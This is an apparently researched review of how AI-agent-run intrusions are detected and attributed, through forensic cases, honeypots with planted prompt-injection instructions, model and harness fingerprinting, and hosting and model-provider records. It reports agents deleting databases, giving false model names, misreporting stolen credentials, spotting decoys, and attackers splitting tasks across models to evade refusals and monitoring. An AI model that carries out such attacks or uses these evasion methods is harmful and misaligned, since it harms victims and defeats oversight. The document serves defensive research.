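The agent's code also included comments on which databases were most worth deleting. People seldom annotate a program they will run once and throw away, so these comments show that a model wrote the code, but not who decided to run it. Clark acknowledges that Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions and therefore couldn't tell whether the Bitcoin address in the ransom note belonged to the operator or was an example the model had copied from software documentation.

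JADEPUFFER also left a scheduled task on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker's machine every 30 minutes. This is ordinary beaconing, as seen in botnets, and the July agents' program on Hugging Face's servers was just as regular. An agent's own steps may be irregular, but beacon detectors should work on the programs it leaves running, unless those programs contact a site the victim's machines already visit.

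In the May report, Clark expected agents to leave a different fingerprint at every target, making detection based on known operators' habits less effective. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a partial counterexample. When the operator returned to the same Langflow server in July, the attack came from the same IP address and the ransom note gave the same contact email. Although the agent wrote new commands, the operator reused the infrastructure, so blocking that IP address would have worked.

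### Files left behind in the July 2026 attack

Sysdig inferred that an agent was involved in its cases, but OpenAI confirmed that one was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The traces from that attack therefore show what agents can leave behind.

HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents were using as dead drops. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including attack tools, command output, stolen files and four separate C2 programs. The summary of its longer study, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, gives the number of objects as 547.

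The uploads ran from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, which was 8 hours and 36 minutes of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. This was a busy period. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions to 11 July. Many of the agents' runs ended within minutes of the last upload, which probably explains why the uploads stopped.

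Much of the work was repetitive. The agents wrote the code for logging in to Hugging Face's server cluster at least three times instead of reusing it. They ran one exploit against six identical copies of a server within six minutes and got exactly the same output each time. They guessed file names one after another when a single directory listing would have shown them all. Four processes serving different dead drops ran on one machine at the same time, and an agent shut down its own persistence program and started a new one while the duplicates kept running.

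HiddenLayer describes an actor with great ability, little memory and no coherent strategy. Possible explanations it gives include short context windows, sandboxes that reset, and many copies of the model working in parallel. HiddenLayer couldn't tell from its files which of these applied, but the investigation inside OpenAI later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Much of the apparent forgetfulness therefore probably came from agents unknowingly duplicating each other's work. A large and badly coordinated human team might leave similar duplicates, though it could hardly spare the labor for so many.

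The agents were inconsistent about secrecy. They encrypted stolen secrets and reconnaissance results with their own scheme, which they rebuilt across four generations of tools. But they compressed their status messages without encrypting them, and most of the infrastructure names in HiddenLayer's report came from those messages. They also left a working AWS credential in a public repository, where any visitor could have taken it until it expired just after midnight.

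The quality of the code varied as much. On the same day, the agents produced correctly built encryption, a signature check built by hand from basic operations, and an eight-line credential stealer that worked but had almost no error handling. Analysts usually judge an attacker by the best tool they find. HiddenLayer argues that this no longer works, because analysts could not tell from the quality of one tool who had made it. A human group that mixes its own code with borrowed programs would pose the same problem.

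Elastic relays a list of tells from Hugging Face's own responders, and it overlaps with these findings:

- retries of actions that had already succeeded,
- strong technical moves followed by malformed or pointless commands,
- roundabout routes that no person would choose,
- names of benchmark tasks in searches,
- large amounts of invented or incoherent input,
- encryption keys and other material left in the open.

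Unusually, the responders could match the agents' own logs with logs from their platform, according to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier on Security quotes. A victim with only its own logs might have missed the pattern. The agents were exposed by their searches for benchmark names, which they made because they were taking a test and which a criminal's agent would have no reason to make. Elastic recommends using signs of agent activity as context for other alerts and advises against blocking anything based on them alone.

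Frequent failure is another doubtful sign of an agent. Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, but the human attacker in the FortiGate campaign also failed constantly. Restraint is a doubtful sign too. Fortune (2026) quotes an observation that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates the request without carrying it out, but JADEPUFFER's agent deleted whole databases.

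### Campaigns identified from the attackers' own files

Unit 42 had the session logs of a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran the DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and controlled it over Telegram. The agent had exposed the logs when, in response to a command, it started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. This also exposed target lists and access keys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender who could see only the attacked systems would have had to infer the model and harness from the requests those systems received.

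In the recovered session, from 7 May 2026, the attacker gave the agent a task, and Unit 42 found no further human input. The agent looked for vulnerable Langflow servers, found that the one candidate had the wrong settings, and gave up on Langflow. It then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a tool for automating office work. It sampled about 100 addresses from the 25,209 exposed n8n systems in China, probed roughly 40, and found three with a vulnerable version. This attempt also failed because all the forms the agent needed required a login.

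The same person also attacked by hand, so this case is the closest in the record to a direct comparison. The manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 marimo notebooks. The agent moved on quickly, but the person persisted when a target seemed to matter, attacking a Malaysian government body for several days, adjusting the settings and returning through a proxy.

The comparison is limited because it sets one agent session against several manual campaigns aimed at different targets and flaws. The "manual" work may also not have been entirely manual, since the attacker had given OpenAI's Codex access to the directories for developing exploits, and Unit 42 found none of its chat logs. Most of the systems that the agent probed would have received little more than a request for a version number, which is far too little to identify an agent.

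The FortiGate attacker also moved on from difficult targets, so giving up early doesn't point to an agent. According to AWS, this attacker could follow AI-written plans but struggled when conditions differed from them, and couldn't debug a failed exploit. This inability contrasts sharply with JADEPUFFER's repairs. AWS recognised AI-written code by comments that merely repeated function names and by elaborate formatting around simple programs. These features show that AI wrote the tools, but a person was still running them in this campaign.

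Unit 42's evidence for AI use in its Latin American cases is even weaker. It rests partly on repeated trial and error, file names containing words such as "creative" and "careful", and numbered versions of scripts, which people have also produced for decades. In the Mexican campaign, the attackers' own server had a web interface for chatting with AI models. This was better evidence, but it showed only that they had access to a chatbot.

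Timing may be more informative than naming. Attackers in a related Brazilian campaign tried to install nine versions of a tunnelling tool in about two hours. When JADEPUFFER's agent returned in July, it went through seven versions of its scripts in under five and a half minutes, and Clark found that each version corrected a specific failure in the one before. These are only two cases, involving different kinds of tool, but they suggest measuring the time from a failure to its correct repair instead of raw speed.

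### What an account platform could see

Most of these signs come from commands on the target's machines, which the platform behind a hijacked account can't see.

| Signature | Reported by | What else could explain it | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential in use at many addresses within seconds | Clark | A rotating proxy, whoever controls it | Account platform |
| Requests for data that the attacker can't know exists | Clark | A script with a list of common names | Target only, or the platform if the data is there |
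| Planning comments and code that explains itself | Clark, Clark | A person running AI-written code | Target, or the platform if it stores the code |
| Output arranged for a program to read | Clark, Clark | Any tool that runs commands remotely | Target only |
| Values carried from one result to the next | Clark | A script that parses results, or a person copying them | Target; partly in a cloud platform's log |
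| A specific repair within seconds of a failure | Clark, Clark | A prepared fallback, or a person with a chatbot | Target; partly at the platform, through failed requests |
| Acting on planted text | Clark, Clark | A scanner that follows links, or a curious person | Whichever party planted the text |
| Finished work repeated and tools rebuilt | HiddenLayer, Elastic | Automatic retries, or a badly coordinated team | Both, if the work passes through the account |
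| Uneven secrecy and mixed quality | HiddenLayer, Elastic | A hurried group with borrowed tools | Platform, if it stores the files |
| Numbered versions and descriptive file names | Unit 42 | Ordinary programming habits | Platform, if it stores the files |

Platforms can most easily see when one credential is used from many addresses, but this is better evidence that the credential was stolen than that an agent is using it. An attacker fixing errors quickly is stronger evidence of an agent, but a platform would see this only when the errors involved its own service. If an agent uses a stolen storage account to upload one file and download it later, the platform may see two successful requests and no errors.

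Stored files are the exception. HiddenLayer learned a good deal about the July attack from two repositories alone, without access to the victim's machines. Detectors such as COMPA and SynchroTrap had no comparable evidence. But the value of stored files depends on what the attacker hides. HiddenLayer couldn't read a significant portion of the payloads because the agents had encrypted them, and if the account had been private, only the platform could have looked at the rest.

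### Why these cases give no error rate

Five of these attacks involved an agent, or probably did: the July attack, the Hermes Agent session and Sysdig's three cases, counting JADEPUFFER's two visits as one. Even if a sign appeared in all five, and they were a random sample of agent-run attacks, it could be present in as few as 55% of such attacks. At that rate, all five would show the sign about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

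The published cases of agent-run attacks probably overstate how often agents leave traces such as an exposed directory or a stray comment. Researchers wrote about these attacks because something in them stood out, often a mistake of this kind. An agent that worked quietly would be more likely to be mistaken for a script or to go unnoticed.

OpenAI's records confirm that agents were involved in the July attack, and session logs confirm the agent that ran DeepSeek. In its own three cases, Sysdig inferred from the signs that an agent was involved, so those cases can't be used as evidence that the signs identify agents unless somebody obtains the attacker's records.

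The false-positive rate is even harder to estimate, because researchers would have to check human-run attacks for the same signs. None of these companies reports doing so. If agents run only a small share of intrusions, even a modest false-positive rate would mean that people were behind most of the intrusions with a given sign. To show with 95% confidence that a sign occurs in fewer than 1% of human-run attacks, researchers would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen attacks and find the sign in none.

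## Honeypots and experiments that identify AI agents

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of forensic reports by running the agents themselves, because they then know which activity came from an agent. They can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. As with decoy credentials, ordinary users have no reason to touch it.

### Planted instructions and response times

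Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built one of the first honeypots for AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe how they modified an existing decoy that imitates a server with remote login. They ran it on ten addresses in several countries, under domain names that seemed to belong to sensitive organisations.

Reworr and Volkov hid instructions for language models in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. One was to enter a meaningless command before continuing. A script would ignore this, but an agent might enter the command, and the honeypot would then display a question about its original instructions. A person could also follow the instructions, so Reworr and Volkov measured response times as well. In their own tests, agents running GPT-4o usually answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to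 read and type. Most ordinary bots answered as quickly as the agents.

In about three months the honeypot logged 8,130,731 attempts and detected eight potential agents. One visitor followed a planted instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but didn't reveal its original instructions. Another also complied but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

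The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 interactions, with data running into December 2025. Fourteen potential agents followed planted instructions, and three of them also passed the timing test. Ten of the 14 attempts came from three IP addresses, so there may have been far fewer than 14 attackers.

Both counts come to roughly one potential agent per million interactions, so a false-positive rate of one in a million would explain all of them. Scripts are unlikely to follow an unexpected instruction by accident, so curious people are the more likely source of false positives. The honeypot could also have missed many agents, because it counted only those that obeyed the planted text. It recorded attacks on only one kind of service, and did so before the agent-run attacks of 2026.

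The timing test is probably less reliable now. A limit of 1.7 seconds would have classified the much slower attacker in Sysdig's case of 10 May 2026 as a person.

Planted instructions, a technique known as prompt injection, have also become less useful for identifying the attacking model. In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues planted a message asking agents to report their model to a particular address. In 30 runs with agents running five recent models, every agent recognised the message as a prompt injection and none gave its real name. Of the 21 agents that had not already seen the word "trap" in the name of a lab machine, 12 then called the system a honeypot or trap.

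Even so, the agents sent something to the requested address 27 times, usually an empty message or a made-up name. A planted instruction may therefore expose an agent even when it doesn't identify the agent's model. But a program that only follows links might also send such a request, as with Sysdig's planted text. *Prompt Injection Experiment* tested planted prompts on a public web page, where 11 of 48 outside requests partly matched the prompts and none matched fully. Many of the partial matches came from the web crawlers of OpenAI and the search company Baidu.

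### Decoys that require a name and some writing

Pasquini and colleagues built Shibboleth, a set of decoy services that make identification part of getting what the agent wants. One imitates a server that holds keys for electricity substations:

1. The agent asks to open a session, and the server requires the name of the model behind the request. It refuses placeholders, badly formed names and the names of retired models.
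2. The agent asks for the keys. The server requires an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
3. The server releases worthless keys after it accepts the last text.

A useful request is one that different agents answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues express this as

δ(g) = E[TV(g(c), g(c′))].

Here c and c′ are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(c) is the distribution of answers that c gives to request g. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and E is the average over all pairs. Suppose one model chooses option A 90% of the time and option B 10%, while another chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. The distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. If both models were equally likely, someone who saw a single answer could correctly identify which model gave it 85% of the time.

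Nobody can calculate δ exactly for real models, so the researchers had AI agents design the decoys, attack them and judge how distinguishable the resulting sessions were. They tuned each decoy on the five models that were hardest to identify. All five were among the 15 models in the final test, which may have raised the scores.

Agents gave a name for themselves in 95% of runs, and at least one false name in 32%. One agent running Grok-4.6 tried 69 different strings in 123 attempts to open a session. Pasquini and colleagues therefore accept the first name that is well formed and not on a list of common false names. This rule identified the correct model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

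If the agent gives no usable name, a classifier compares its wording with text from known models. It breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters and gives more weight to fragments that are common in that text but rare elsewhere. The result is a long list of numbers, which the classifier averages over everything the agent wrote. Let f be this average, Tₘ the average for known model m, and μ the average over all the models. The classifier picks the model with the highest

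cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ),

where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|) is close to 1 when two lists point in the same direction. With only two fragments, an agent at (3, 1) would score 0.99 against a model at (2, 1) and 0.60 against one at (1, 3), after subtraction of μ, so the classifier would choose the first model.

The main test gave agents seven kinds of attack task, including finding vulnerabilities and collecting credentials. Random guessing would be correct about 7% of the time.

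| Decoy | Declared name only | Wording only | Name, then wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with substation keys | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk that approves changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Server with remote login | 84% | Not tested | Not tested |

The combined method's accuracy stayed at 90–92% when the researchers trained the classifier without one of the harnesses or tasks and tested it on the missing one. But this accuracy depends mostly on agents answering honestly when asked to name their model. Classifying by wording alone was right only about half the time in the main test, and in 36% of runs on the first decoy when the task was new.

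### Checks on the harness

The harness affects what an agent writes much less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for differences in how the software handles ordinary work. They built a decoy that imitates a controller for installing software on many machines. It checks three things:

- **Hidden credentials.** A log contains three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses mask certain formats before the model reads them, so the credential that the agent tries to use, and whether it is complete, helps identify the harness.
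- **Waiting time.** The decoy delays one answer for 150 seconds. Some harnesses end the request after a fixed time, and others let the model continue while the request is still open.
- **Simultaneous requests.** The agent has to check several machines. Some harnesses run such checks at the same time, and others run them one by one.

The method rules out any harness that is inconsistent with an observation. It identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, with 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code. The researchers wrote the rules beforehand from the harnesses' published defaults instead of fitting them to the same runs, which makes the result more convincing.

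The test was small, with only about 75 runs, inferred from the six misses. Three of the misses were short sessions of four to six requests in which no check produced an answer. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran on Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the effects of the model from those of its harness.

### When agents hide their identity

Pasquini and colleagues repeated the test on the change-approval desk with six models, instructing each agent to give a false name. The agents complied in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy also fell, because it accepts any valid name before checking the wording.

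The wording classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 81% without the instruction to 77% with it. The researchers then changed the combined method to accept a name only if they had writing samples from that model, which raised its accuracy on the lying agents to 79%. All three false names belonged to models without samples, so the test doesn't show how well the revised method handles other false names.

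Wording worked surprisingly well here, reaching 77% compared with 54% on the same decoy in the main test. The six models were only slightly easier to identify than average, at about 53% in the main test against 49% for all 15. This experiment used only one task, which may have made each model's sessions more alike. The result is good evidence that wording can identify a model despite a false name, but accuracy may be lower for attacks with varied aims.

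Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which one attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when prompted to look for decoys, and in 19% without that prompt. But suspicion doesn't always protect an agent. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the attack framework ARTEX against web applications that contained decoys and fake secrets. Although ARTEX's instructions advised scepticism about convenient shortcuts, it reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those 30 tasks, the same report correctly labelled another item as a decoy.

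### Shell commands and browsing habits

Shibboleth gets agents to write text they might not otherwise write. Other methods use only what an agent does during its task. Trace, a system that Ediga and Chattopadhyay published in 2026, identifies the family of the model behind an attack from the shell commands the agent types on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identified the right family in 98% of sessions with seven models. The test used one model from each family and a single scenario without variations, so it didn't show whether Trace recognises other models from the same families or works on a different target.

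*AgentTrace* (2026) describes a method that instructs an agent to copy ambiguous text into a tool call and identifies the model from how the agent repairs the resulting errors. A company under attack can't normally give the attacker's agent instructions, so this method is better suited to checking which model a supplier's agent really uses.

Most of the other studies observe agents that browse websites. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a purpose-built website. Each agent contributed 1,000 sessions, and the students contributed 546 in total. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped it, and some clicked buttons without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier that used such habits and browser details detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's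 bot detection detected one.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also used details of how each visitor's software sets up its connection. Their classifier distinguished six agents, human visitors and conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy on their own website. After only three requests, its F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate D as 2PD/(P + D), was just over 60%. Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have told those three apart by their harnesses.

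*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed passive study of how to identify the model behind an agent. It ran 14 models through one harness on tasks at Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between actions. It reports a best F1 score of 96% for a single model and an average between 73% and 79% over all 14, depending on the task. Timing was the most informative feature. Random delays made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy.

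The results also depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 14 models, first 10 actions | 27% |
| 14 models, first 50 actions | 56% |
| 14 models, whole session | 75% |
| 14 models, trained on one website and tested on the other | 26–30% |
| 6 models, same harness in training and testing | 80–83% |
| 6 models, different harness in testing | 10–21% |

Random guessing among six models would score about 17%, so changing the harness removed nearly all the useful information. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to 74–81%, but this requires examples from every harness that might appear. The wording classifier in Shibboleth lost at most four percentage points on an unseen harness, although it started from a much lower score. An agent's wording may be less distinctive than its timing but easier to recognise in unfamiliar conditions.

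A network operator may be able to recognise an agent without seeing clicks or text. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), agents built for particular tasks leave recognisable patterns in the encrypted traffic between agent and user. In an attack, this traffic runs between the attacker and their agent, so the target would not normally see it.

### What a list of candidates leaves out

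All the high scores come from tests in which the classifier picks from a list that includes the right model. With seven models on the list, it can find the right one by ruling out the other six. When Lugoloobi and colleagues expanded their list from two models to 14, F1 on one Wikipedia task fell from 97% to 78%. A real attacker could be using any of hundreds of models, including a private or modified one.

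If 30% of attackers used a model that is not on the list, and the classifier were right 90% of the time for the rest, it would name the right model for 63% of all attackers. It would also give a wrong name to every attacker in the other 30%, unless it could answer "unknown".

Recognising an unknown model is difficult. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the classifier's list of known models and measured whether the classifier rated its sessions as less familiar than those of the models still on the list. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown session is rated less familiar than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance. Most results were above 0.6, and the best was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was on the list, scored 0.38 on a shopping task when it was removed, which means its sessions were usually rated more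 familiar than those of known models.

Shibboleth's wording classifier can add a new model without retraining, but it labels every text as the nearest model it already knows. An agent that states its model's name can reveal one the classifier doesn't know. In a small public trial, one decoy recorded an attacker that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness called DeepSeek Harness. Pasquini and colleagues had included neither in their tests. This shows that agents outside the laboratory will sometimes answer questions about their identity, but it is harder to establish whether the answer was true because the researchers didn't have the attacker's records.

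### From one decoy to a chain of accounts

The agents in the July 2026 attack collected accounts and services at several companies, but nearly all these experiments observe an agent at only one decoy or website, and none tests whether a detector can connect its activity across services. An agent that briefly uses a hijacked storage account doesn't need to move a mouse or write a sentence, and its few requests would give a classifier little data. Even on web pages that recorded every click, the first ten actions were far too few to identify most models. A storage company also couldn't easily copy Shibboleth, because it would have to ask all its customers to explain their uploads in writing.

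In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents. Developers often use such agents under their own accounts, so the account name doesn't reveal the agent. An intruder's agent working from a compromised account would also appear under the owner's name. But the study covers ordinary software development, and telling five agents apart is a different task from detecting an unauthorised user.

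Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who tried to follow agents across the open web by searching for unusual names and phrases that the agents had reused elsewhere. They traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were a handful of posts, and much of the work lacks independent confirmation. The method resembles a search for known indicators of compromise, and it works only if agents leave readable text in public.

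Identifying an agent also does little to show whether its activity is malicious. The security company Sophos describes a harmless agent that tried to download Python from its official website. The agent chose a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, then switched to another after security software blocked several attempts. Changing methods after a failure was among the better signs of an agent in Sysdig's cases, but legitimate agents normally do this too.

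Knowing which model an agent uses helps detect attacks only if attackers use that model more often than other people do. Suppose one agent session in 1,000 is malicious, and a certain model runs 30% of the malicious sessions and 10% of the harmless ones. Identifying that model with certainty would raise the probability that a session is malicious only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Knowing the model also doesn't tell investigators who is using it. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which gave agents the profiles of known hacking groups, found that different attackers' traces become more alike when they use the same agent.

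An attempt to use a decoy credential is much better evidence of malice, whether a person or a program makes it. In Roh and colleagues' experiment, when a visitor used a fake credential, opened a decoy page or attacked a part of the application marked as risky, the system sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 applications without this defence and none with it, although only 31 of the 40 runs with the defence were valid. The researchers gave each attacker a separate entrance, so the system could always group each attacker's requests correctly. A defender on the open internet would have to group them by address or session, which is difficult when an attacker keeps changing address.

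## What model companies and hosting platforms can see

The company whose model an attacking agent runs on can read the agent's instructions, and a hosting platform has the history of any account the agent takes over. Targets and honeypots observe the agent only from outside.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the group's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

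The operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a credential, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The operators made the main decisions themselves, including when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials on further systems, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the systems behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

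A target could see scans, logins and database queries on its own systems. Anthropic could also see the operators' false story about security testing and the same group working against many targets in parallel. It also saw that Claude sometimes made errors a target could hardly have noticed, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check Claude's results.

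Anthropic says only that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Presumably each request looked harmless enough to pass, and the pattern over time raised suspicion. At the campaign's peak, the group's agents performed several operations per second. Anthropic already knew that a model was issuing the commands, so the speed showed that nobody was approving them one by one. The company doesn't disclose how long the campaign had run before it was detected, or how often the same system flags harmless customers. That false-positive rate matters a great deal because real security testers also scan networks and test credentials for hours.

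Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. Anthropic gave no grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. It also didn't explain how it measured the 80–90% of work done by AI, or say whether that figure counts the human effort of building the attack software. Anthropic's own examples add to the doubt, because it put the human share at 10–20% of total effort, but in the two examples that give times, the person's share of the hours works out at between 1% and 14%. The overall figure must include other work or use a different measure.

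The report also contains no IP addresses, domains or file hashes, so other companies couldn't search their logs for the group. None of this casts much doubt on the central finding, since Anthropic could see the agents' requests directly, but nobody outside the company can check the percentage.

### Agents that assemble infrastructure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, used agents to build much of its attack infrastructure. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation.

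The group's automated workflows researched and registered domains, set up servers for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched the C2 channels for successful break-ins. The human operator mostly refined the workflows. The group also used stolen administrator credentials at three or more companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi to redirect guests to its own servers. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no person involved.

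A domain registrar would have seen an ordinary purchase, and a Wi-Fi company would have seen a settings change by someone with a valid login. Anthropic could have seen both as parts of one operation, possibly before any victim received an email. The group still targeted more than 20 organisations and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Anthropic gives no date for its first alert, so it is unclear whether the company missed early signs or the damage came quickly.

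Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft therefore had evidence of the operation's theft and malware delivery, while Anthropic had evidence of the same attackers' use of a model. Anthropic shared information with industry partners "where appropriate" but doesn't say whether the two companies compared records during the attacks.

Another group, GTG-50020, used bots to mass-produce accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. The bots signed up, passed the identity checks and saved the verified accounts for later operations. Each marketplace would have seen what looked like another new customer.

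Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount Google's 2025 report on PROMPTFLUX, malware that sends Gemini an instruction to rewrite its source code every hour. The victim's network operator would see only an encrypted connection to a popular service, as with a dead drop, while Google could read the request. OpenAI's closest counterpart is its report on its own agents in the July 2026 attack.

### Stolen and resold model access

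A model account can be a compromised account too. Anthropic lists three advantages for the thief, who can resell the access, run attacks at the owner's expense, and leave the owner's name on the activity. Its report describes several cases:

- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, stole AI keys during break-ins. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
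- GTG-50020 obtained keys for several companies' models from an AI vendor's testing system and switched its own attacks to them. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.
- GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys, so the requests blended with those of the real owners. Of 42 organisations on the target list, the hacktivist got into at least 14.

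Anthropic says that all the stolen keys came from customers' systems and not its own.

An intruder using a stolen key looks like a paying customer to the model company. But the company can read the requests, which gives it an advantage over most storage platforms. If a key serves one shop's chatbot, its requests should be very consistent, and a series of network scans should stand out. The campaigns that lasted three weeks and a month suggest that detection is slower in practice, or that many keys have more varied uses. Blocking a key also shuts down any product its owner runs on it.

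Resale makes an account's history less useful. Fraudulent resellers use up one stolen key after another, so a single key may carry requests from many buyers, and a buyer's attack may be spread over many keys. Buyers may not get the model they paid for. GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude, silently sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials. An attacker who bought from such a seller could be wrong about which model ran the attack, and so could an investigator who relied on the attacker's records.

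On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency blaming attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency names ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention. Some of the rise could come from victims getting better at recognising these tools, because the agency relies on incidents that organisations report.

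Model companies see little of an attack that runs on an open model, and when an attacker uses a resold account, the company sees the activity under someone else's name. The agency considers the frameworks noisy and easy to detect. Because the noise appears at the target, targets may for now be better placed than model companies to catch this kind of attack, though the agency warns that future frameworks may be quieter.

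### Private models and divided work

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, its developer can't see the attack. Open-weight models used to be considerably less capable than closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in April 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.6 on the hacking benchmark CyberGym. A cloud company might notice unusual computing activity if the attacker rents a server to run the model, but no one else can see the model running on hardware the attacker owns.

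Some attackers divide the work between commercial models. A campaign against the Mexican government used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In an experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, researchers got models to write malicious code 43% of the time when they split the task between Claude 3 Opus and a Llama model, compared with 3% when they used either model alone. The models are now old, and the experiment measured whether they would comply, not whether a monitoring system would have caught the user. But splitting a task makes both refusal and detection harder because each company receives only a fragment that may look harmless.

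An attacker can also use a victim's own agent. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, attackers used malicious prompts to make agents already installed on victims' machines help steal credentials. The model company would have received those requests from a real customer's account and usual computer.

### Records held by hosting platforms

Hosting platforms hold three kinds of record that are useful here.

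| Record | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | A new address, device or token, or a change of habits | Whether the owner, the owner's agent or an intruder caused the change |
| Stored contents | Attack tools, stolen files, commands left in a dead drop | Anything the intruder encrypted before uploading it |
| Network logs | Who connected, when, and how much data moved | Who was using the relay that the traffic came from |

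The contents of customers' files are often the best evidence, as the two repositories from the July attack showed, but they are also the most private. Customers expect a storage company not to read their files without a reason, and one login from a new address is a weak reason.

The July agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services, and each service could see only the activity on its own platform. Even if a platform's detector flagged the session, an analyst might never look at it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed.

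A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the services lose by working separately. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and a login from a new address followed by an upload is 100 times as common in those sessions as in harmless ones. A platform that sees this sign should put the probability of an intruder at about 1%. If two platforms each saw it and knew that the same party was behind both sessions, the probability would rise to about 50%. With three platforms, it would be about 99%.

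This assumes that harmless coincidences are independent, and often they aren't. A customer who connects a new AI assistant to several accounts on the same day would produce the same signs on all of them. One party using accounts that belong to unrelated people would be stronger evidence. EvilCohort looked for this pattern within one company, but here somebody would have to look across several. The platforms would also need a way to recognise the same party. The July agents sent many requests through a sandbox at Modal, but plenty of harmless customers may share Modal's addresses.

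### Verifiable agent identifiers

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose three ways to combine these views. The first is an identifier that an agent presents to every service it uses. It needs a persistent number that others can verify cryptographically, a description of the agent (its operator, model and permissions, and the person who authorised it), and a registry that can issue and revoke identifiers.

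In one example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. The insurer checks the agent's signed token against the registry and learns that the agent may only submit claims. When the agent asks for a patient's past records, the insurer blocks it, warns other health organisations about that identifier and contacts the hospital. The hospital then finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

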